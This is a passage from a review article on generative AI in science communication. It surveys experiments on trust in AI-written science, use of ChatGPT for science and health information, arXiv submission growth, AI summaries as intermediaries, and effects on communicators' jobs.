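| Term for the shift between the two surveys | Knowledge gain | Attitude change |
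| Main analysis of users' experience | Quantile regression, because the ratings clustered at the extremes | Ordinary linear regression, with quantile regression as a check |
| Description of the 0.2-point difference | Nearly 4% | Nearly 6% |
| Possible causes of the negative replies | Not discussed | Bias in the training data, or the users' own wording |

The new term is an improvement, because the surveys asked whether people thought climate change was real and caused by humans, not what they knew about it. The added explanation is more important. If doubters wrote to GPT-3 in more negative language, it may have continued in the same tone, as a model trained to predict likely text would. The conversation would still be unpleasant, but this would not mean that GPT-3 treated two people differently when they wrote the same thing.

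There are also reasons to be cautious about the change in attitudes. The "opinion minority" was the lowest-scoring quarter of a sample that mostly accepted climate change, so it included mild doubters as well as deniers. People who score unusually low on one survey also tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing happens in between. The study had no comparison group that took both surveys without chatting, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.2-point change came from GPT-3. Kaiping Chen, who led the research, made only a modest claim in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, and did not suggest that the doubters now fully accepted human-caused climate change.

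### How readers judge AI-written science

Experiments can separate such effects better because researchers decide at random who sees which text. The best-known early one is *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), by Giovanni Spitale and two colleagues at the University of Zurich. They showed 697 people true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. Participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's true tweets as true, against 72% of the human ones. They recognised its false tweets as false slightly less often than the human ones (89% against 92%), and they could not tell which tweets came from AI.

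These results support both the hopes and the fears in Schäfer's essay, though the gain for true tweets was four times the loss for false ones. But AI could still help a campaigner spread falsehoods if it is about as persuasive as people and much cheaper.

AI did less well against experts. In a study of arguments for flu vaccination, published in JCOM in 2025, Beckmann and colleagues surveyed 294 people in Germany and ran an experiment with 1,029. Participants rated arguments from medical experts higher than AI-generated ones, and the gap was larger when they knew the source of each argument. It was also larger among people with more trust in science or in Germany's vaccination committee, but trust in AI made no difference. Differences in study design help explain the contrast with the tweet study, which compared GPT-3 with ordinary Twitter users rather than specialists. The tasks also differed,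 since participants in that study judged whether short claims were true, while those in this one judged how strong arguments were.

The second of two further experiments in Germany, published in 2026, shows that a label alone can lower readers' trust. In February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some believed it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, others from a human scientist. Participants found the scientist more objective and more trustworthy, by 5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had expected the chatbot to benefit from a reputation for objectivity. The difference is clear but modest, and the chatbot's score is still well above the midpoint.

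The first of the two experiments, in October 2023, tested a general warning like the one OpenAI displays under ChatGPT. Such a warning is the cheapest remedy for inaccuracy that a company can offer. Half of the 508 participants learned that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. This did not significantly affect how much they trusted the chatbot or believed what it told them. More than half could not correctly recall the warning afterwards, but it had no significant effect even on those who could. People's existing attitude to chatbots mattered far more.

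Everything the participants read about sunscreen was correct, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have noticed a mistake. The participants also did not type their own questions, and being able to do so is the feature of chatbots that Schäfer valued most. They gave their ratings straight after a single reading, so the experiments also cannot show whether they would still believe the information a month later or buy a different sunscreen.

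A message's appearance can also affect trust. In another experiment in JCOM's special issue, 491 people judged AI-generated avatars presenting science. They trusted the more realistic avatars more, although earlier research had suggested that near-human figures can make people uneasy. Realism may therefore help communicators, but it would also make a wrong script more believable. Participants also credited male avatars with more expertise.

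### AI as a coach for researchers

Researchers can also use AI to practise explaining their work, which avoids some of these problems because a human still writes the text. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to interview researchers as a science journalist would. They had another model write imaginary interviews based on about 18,000 pairs of papers and press releases. They trained the small models on these interviews, then trained them further to favour questions about a study's impact on society and requests to clarify technical terms.

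Nine doctoral students in computer science then tried one of the trained models and an ordinary version of the same model, Llama 3. With each, they discussed one of their own papers for ten minutes and then spent ten minutes writing a summary for lay readers. Seven of the nine preferred the trained journalist model for learning to communicate. One student said it "made me think deeper about the points I was making". Most students gave the ordinary chatbot instructions and left much of the work to it.

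The students, however, rated the two systems equally at helping them use everyday language. No lay readers judged the summaries, so the study shows that the students liked the method, but not that they explained their work better. The comparison system, ordinary Llama 3, was also fairly weak by 2026.

*PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a paper into a short video, with a script, pictures and a voiceover that the researcher can revise. Schäfer expected something close to this when he described skilled users combining several tools by hand. Eighteen researchers made videos with the system. They and 100 people recruited online compared the results with videos from two existing services, one that reads out plain summaries over the paper's figures and one that adds slang and footage of video games. Participants found PaperTok's videos more engaging and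 about as informative. Like the ratings in the sunscreen experiments, these are impressions, and a viewer who has not read the paper cannot judge whether the video is accurate.

### The predicted flood

Schäfer also relayed the worry that AI would produce so much text that reliable information would be hard to find. The clearest sign of such an increase comes from scholarly publishing. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author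 cap* (*Times Higher Education*, 2026).

These figures show that the people who screen papers are under pressure, and that arXiv blames AI for it. They count papers, not errors, so they do not measure "wrongness at scale". The total can include thin papers that are correct, and sound papers by researchers who used AI to polish their English. Few people outside research read arXiv, so a mistake there usually has to pass through a journalist, a press office or a chatbot before it reaches the public. Mistakes could reach the public more often if moderators and reviewers have less time for each paper, but submission counts cannot show whether this happens.

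## Surveys and interviews on trust, use and jobs

Surveys can measure whether people choose to ask a chatbot about science, which an experiment doesn't show when researchers give every participant the text to read. They can also measure whether people would believe the answer.

### Trust in Germany in 2023

Figures on public trust in AI followed within months of Schäfer's essay. In August 2023, a market research company telephoned 1,037 people aged 14 and over for the German science barometer, a yearly survey of attitudes to science run by the non-profit Wissenschaft im Dialog. Some of the questions were about "programs such as ChatGPT". Schäfer and colleagues analysed the answers in a 2024 article in JCOM.

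In one survey, only 17% of respondents trusted chatbots to reproduce scientific content, while 46% did not and 36% were undecided. The article's discussion gives the first figure as 13%, apparently by mistake. In the same survey, 56% trusted science and research, so most of the doubt was about the chatbot rather than science.

Trust varied far more by age than by gender, education, income or size of town, where differences were small. Among people aged 14 to 29, 46% trusted the programs, compared with 10 to 17% in the older age groups. A single survey cannot show whether young people will keep this trust as they get older or lose some of it after getting a few bad answers.

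About half of the respondents liked the idea that AI could explain complex science very simply (53%) or give examples and answer questions when something was unclear (50%). Only a third liked the idea of a human-like conversation about science. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that Germans do not see human-like interaction as a benefit. That is a fair reading of the last figure, but the 50% who liked getting examples and answers are more relevant to the essay's hope for dialogue at scale, because a reader who asks what "assemblage" means wants an answer and may not care whether the exchange feels human.

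Worries were more common than enthusiasm. Between 62 and 66% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, poor source checking and limited transparency about how the programs produce their answers.

The researchers also tested a model of where trust in AI comes from. The model assumes that age, education and income affect how people see science's influence on their lives, that this view affects their trust in science, and that trust in science and trust in AI may each affect the other. The researchers then estimated how strong each link must be to match people's answers. The link from trust in science to trust in AI was fairly strong, but the reverse link was not significant. If the model is right, people who trust science extend some of that trust to a chatbot that explains it, but trusting the chatbot does not make them trust science more.

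This result is tentative because the model fitted the data only moderately well, scoring 0.76 on a common measure of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.9. Respondents also answered all the questions in one telephone call, so the inferred direction of influence depends heavily on the assumptions in the diagram. Questioning the same people again a year later would be a better test. It might also show whether a chatbot's mistakes damage trust in science, which was hard to study in 2023 because few Germans had used one for long.

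### Who asks ChatGPT about science

In *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*, Greussing and colleagues measured use as well as trust. They surveyed 4,320 people in seven countries in July and August 2023, and a year later put largely the same questions to 4,449 other people in the same countries. The share who used ChatGPT to look for science-related information rose from 9% to 19%.

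The growth came from more people using ChatGPT in general. Regular users rose from 13% of respondents to 31%, while the share of them who looked up science fell slightly, from 67% to 62%.

| Country | Regular ChatGPT users, 2023 | Share of regular users who looked up science, 2023 | The same share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 26% | 84% | 78% |
| South Korea | 17% | 65% | 65% |
| Israel | 16% | 64% | 69% |
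| United States | 11% | 69% | 56% |
| Germany | 10% | 54% | 54% |
| Australia | 9% | 53% | 49% |
| Denmark | 9% | 54% | 63% |

Changes within single countries are less reliable than the overall trend. Denmark's figure for 2023, for example, comes from only 43 regular users, 23 of whom had looked up science. Sampling a few different people could account for much of the apparent increase.

These surveys give little support to the hope that chatbots will bring science to people it does not usually reach, though they are only a rough test. In 2024, people who asked ChatGPT about science reported coming across science and technology news more often than non-users did in all seven countries. They were also younger than average, and about half of them used other AI tools as well. For most of them, ChatGPT was probably an extra source on a subject they already followed. Some may still have been new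 to science, which the averages would not show, and others may work in science themselves.

People who used generative AI to look up science trusted it more than non-users did, by half a point on a five-point scale. Overall, they also knew more about its weaknesses, though not in Germany, Australia or the United States.

In 2024, science seekers in Taiwan had the highest trust in generative AI of the seven countries (4.0 out of 5) and the best knowledge of how AI works, but they scored lowest on three questions about the quality of its information, averaging 1.2 correct answers. Science seekers in Denmark had the lowest trust (3.2) and did best on those three questions (2.3). The Taiwanese result suggests that understanding the technology is not enough to make people more cautious, though a comparison of two countries cannot prove that knowing its weaknesses does. A course on how language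 models work might leave out what readers most need to know, that a fluent answer can be wrong.

The samples were also limited to people who had joined online survey panels voluntarily, and such people tend to be more at ease with digital media than the general public. Each year's sample was separate, so the surveys cannot show how any one person's habits changed. All seven countries are affluent, and Greussing and colleagues cite an estimate that low-income economies account for less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic. This suggests a gap in access, known as a first-level digital divide, that is much larger than any difference among the seven. There may also be a smaller divide within these countries, because most users relied only on free versions, which in 2024 were often less capable than the paid ones.

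### The science barometers of 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys are hard to compare with those of 2023, because both the German and the Swiss barometers changed their methods in 2025. The German one moved from telephone interviews to an online panel. Its organisers also ran a telephone survey that year to measure the effect of the change, and Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Science Barometer 2025* (2025) reports the results. Trust in science was almost the same online (54%) as by telephone (53%). But only 42% of online respondents felt they personally benefited from science, compared with 62% of telephone respondents. The method alone can therefore produce a gap of 20 points, and nobody has made the same check for trust in AI.

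That edition concentrated on polarisation, so the Swiss barometer is the better source on AI for 2025. Schäfer is one of its three leaders. The survey switched from the telephone to online and paper questionnaires. In June and July, 1,548 people completed them, and half of them were asked about AI. The Wissenschaftsbarometer Schweiz (2025) reports that about a quarter used programs such as ChatGPT very often and 30% never did. Only 14% had high or very high trust in what AI told them about science, while 47% had low or very low trust. Trust in science itself was 60%.

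These figures are similar to the German ones from two years earlier (17% and 46%). The country, wording and method differ, so the similarity does not prove that trust stayed the same. It does make it unlikely that most people had come to trust generative AI after two years of better models and growing use.

Niels Mede, another of the Swiss barometer's leaders, spoke of "healthy skepticism" in the University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025). Such skepticism is healthy if it leads people to check a chatbot's answers, but not if they act on the answers anyway. Asking people whether they trust chatbots doesn't reveal which they do.

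The German barometer of 2026, which dealt with health, makes this problem more pressing. Half of the respondents found health information hard to understand, and a quarter used AI for it, according to *Ein gesundes Misstrauen ist angebracht* (2026), an interview with the communication researcher Constanze Rossmann. Ronzheimer's *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2026* (2026), a report for the newspaper taz, puts AI use at 28%, and at four in ten among younger people. Doctors, pharmacists and other medical staff were still far ahead, at 73%.

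The organisers also asked why people turned to each source. Project leader Bastian Kremer and programme leader Miriam Nagels discussed the answers with Resch-Esser (2026) in *KI scheint vor allem die Rolle der Übersetzerin zu spielen* ("AI mainly seems to play the role of translator").

| Reason for using the source | AI | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach | 67% | 30% |
| Easy to understand | 63% | 45% |
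| Trustworthy | 6% | 41% |

Another 63% mentioned the chance to have an exchange with the AI. This is some of the best support so far for Schäfer's view that people would value being able to ask questions. But only 6% chose AI because they trusted it. That figure appears to count people who gave trust as a reason for using AI, so it is not a fall from the 17% of 2023. Someone can trust a source moderately and still use it mainly because it is available at any hour.

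The barometer also found that 40% of people with a high level of formal education used AI as a source of health information, compared with 16% of those with a low level. Nagels found this striking because people use AI for its plain language, which ought to help those with less education most. Age may explain part of the gap, since older Germans have less formal schooling on average and use AI less.

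Skill is harder to measure than use. The Swiss survey asked people to rate their own competence with AI. Average ratings ranged from 2.81 out of 5 in Ticino to 3.37 in the Zurich region, and were higher in towns than in the countryside. This fits a second-level digital divide, meaning a gap in skill, but people can be confident without being competent. A proper test would give people a chatbot and a scientific question and check who got the right answer.

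Estimates of use also vary widely between surveys. Bitkom's *8 von 10 suchen bei Krankheit oder Beschwerden Rat im Netz* (2026), from the German digital industry's association, reported that 70% take health advice from AI. It appeared within a week of the barometer's results, so the difference probably comes from the questions asked or the people surveyed. Some people may also not realise they use AI, because search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their results.

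### What a chatbot does as an intermediary

Those AI-written answers also change the position of the original publishers. Search engines and chatbots are both information intermediaries, but search engine users choose a page and can see who wrote it, while a chatbot selects the material and writes the answer. Greussing and colleagues therefore describe generative AI as a communicator in its own right, unlike other media, which mainly carry what people have written.

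When a reader asks a chatbot why heat changes the mix of corals on a reef, the answer may combine a journal article, a university press release and a newspaper report in four smooth sentences. If it names none of these sources, the scientists become invisible to the reader, who cannot tell that a marine biologist did the fieldwork or that a journalist asked another expert to comment on it.

In *KI als Vermittlungsinstanz zwischen Wissenschaft und Öffentlichkeit*, Nicole Hillebrand, who co-leads a German task force on AI in science communication, told Resch-Esser (2026) why it matters when AI answers lack sources. Readers judge a scientific claim partly by who makes it and on what grounds, and an answer without sources shows them neither. If the answer is wrong, it is also hard to find out whether the original source was wrong, the AI summarised it badly, or the AI added something that no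 source contained. Readers could end up blaming scientists for the AI's mistake.

A working group that grew out of the task force has drafted a label for science communication. It shows how much AI went into a text and whether a responsible person with the right expertise has checked it. The information about checking makes the label better than a plain "made with AI" notice, which may lower trust in a correct text, as the sunscreen experiment suggests. But the label goes on what communicators publish, so someone who reads only a chatbot's answer will not see it unless the answer includes it.

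### Lost visits and lost jobs

Hillebrand said users click on search results less often when an AI summary appears above them, but gave no figures. Hillebrand stressed that this does not necessarily make research institutions less visible, since their findings can still appear in the summary under their name, and advised institutions to monitor how AI presents their work.

Chatbots had not widely replaced other news sources in Germany by 2026. Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026) found that only 5% of German internet users got news from chatbots, compared with 36% from social media. The figure for health information is several times higher, which suggests that people use chatbots more to answer questions than to follow events. Websites that explain diseases or scientific terms may therefore lose visitors sooner than those that report new discoveries.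 Universities can bear such a loss because their income does not depend on page views, but magazines that depend on advertising would have less money for staff.

The clearest observed change among communicators is in how they work. Justus Henke surveyed the communication departments of German universities in 2023 and 2024 and found that their use of generative AI had grown so much that he called it "the new normal" in the title of his article. Adoption alone is weak evidence about employment, because a department might use the time it saves to answer more enquiries or to leave a post empty when someone retires.

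In a 2025 article, Lars Guenther and colleagues report on interviews with 30 science journalists in Germany about what they expect from AI. Its title quotes the hope of moving "away from this duty of chronicler and towards the unicorn", presumably by leaving routine reports to AI and spending the time on stories that nobody else has. Such interviews help explain how journalists think about their work, but 30 people cannot represent a profession, and their employers may want the saved time used differently.

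Schäfer's warning about jobs is still mostly a forecast. The redundancies at *Cosmos* came before its experiment with AI, so they are better evidence of economic trouble than of AI replacing staff. To separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by economic trouble, researchers would have to follow staff numbers and budgets for several years, and compare press offices and newsrooms that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not.
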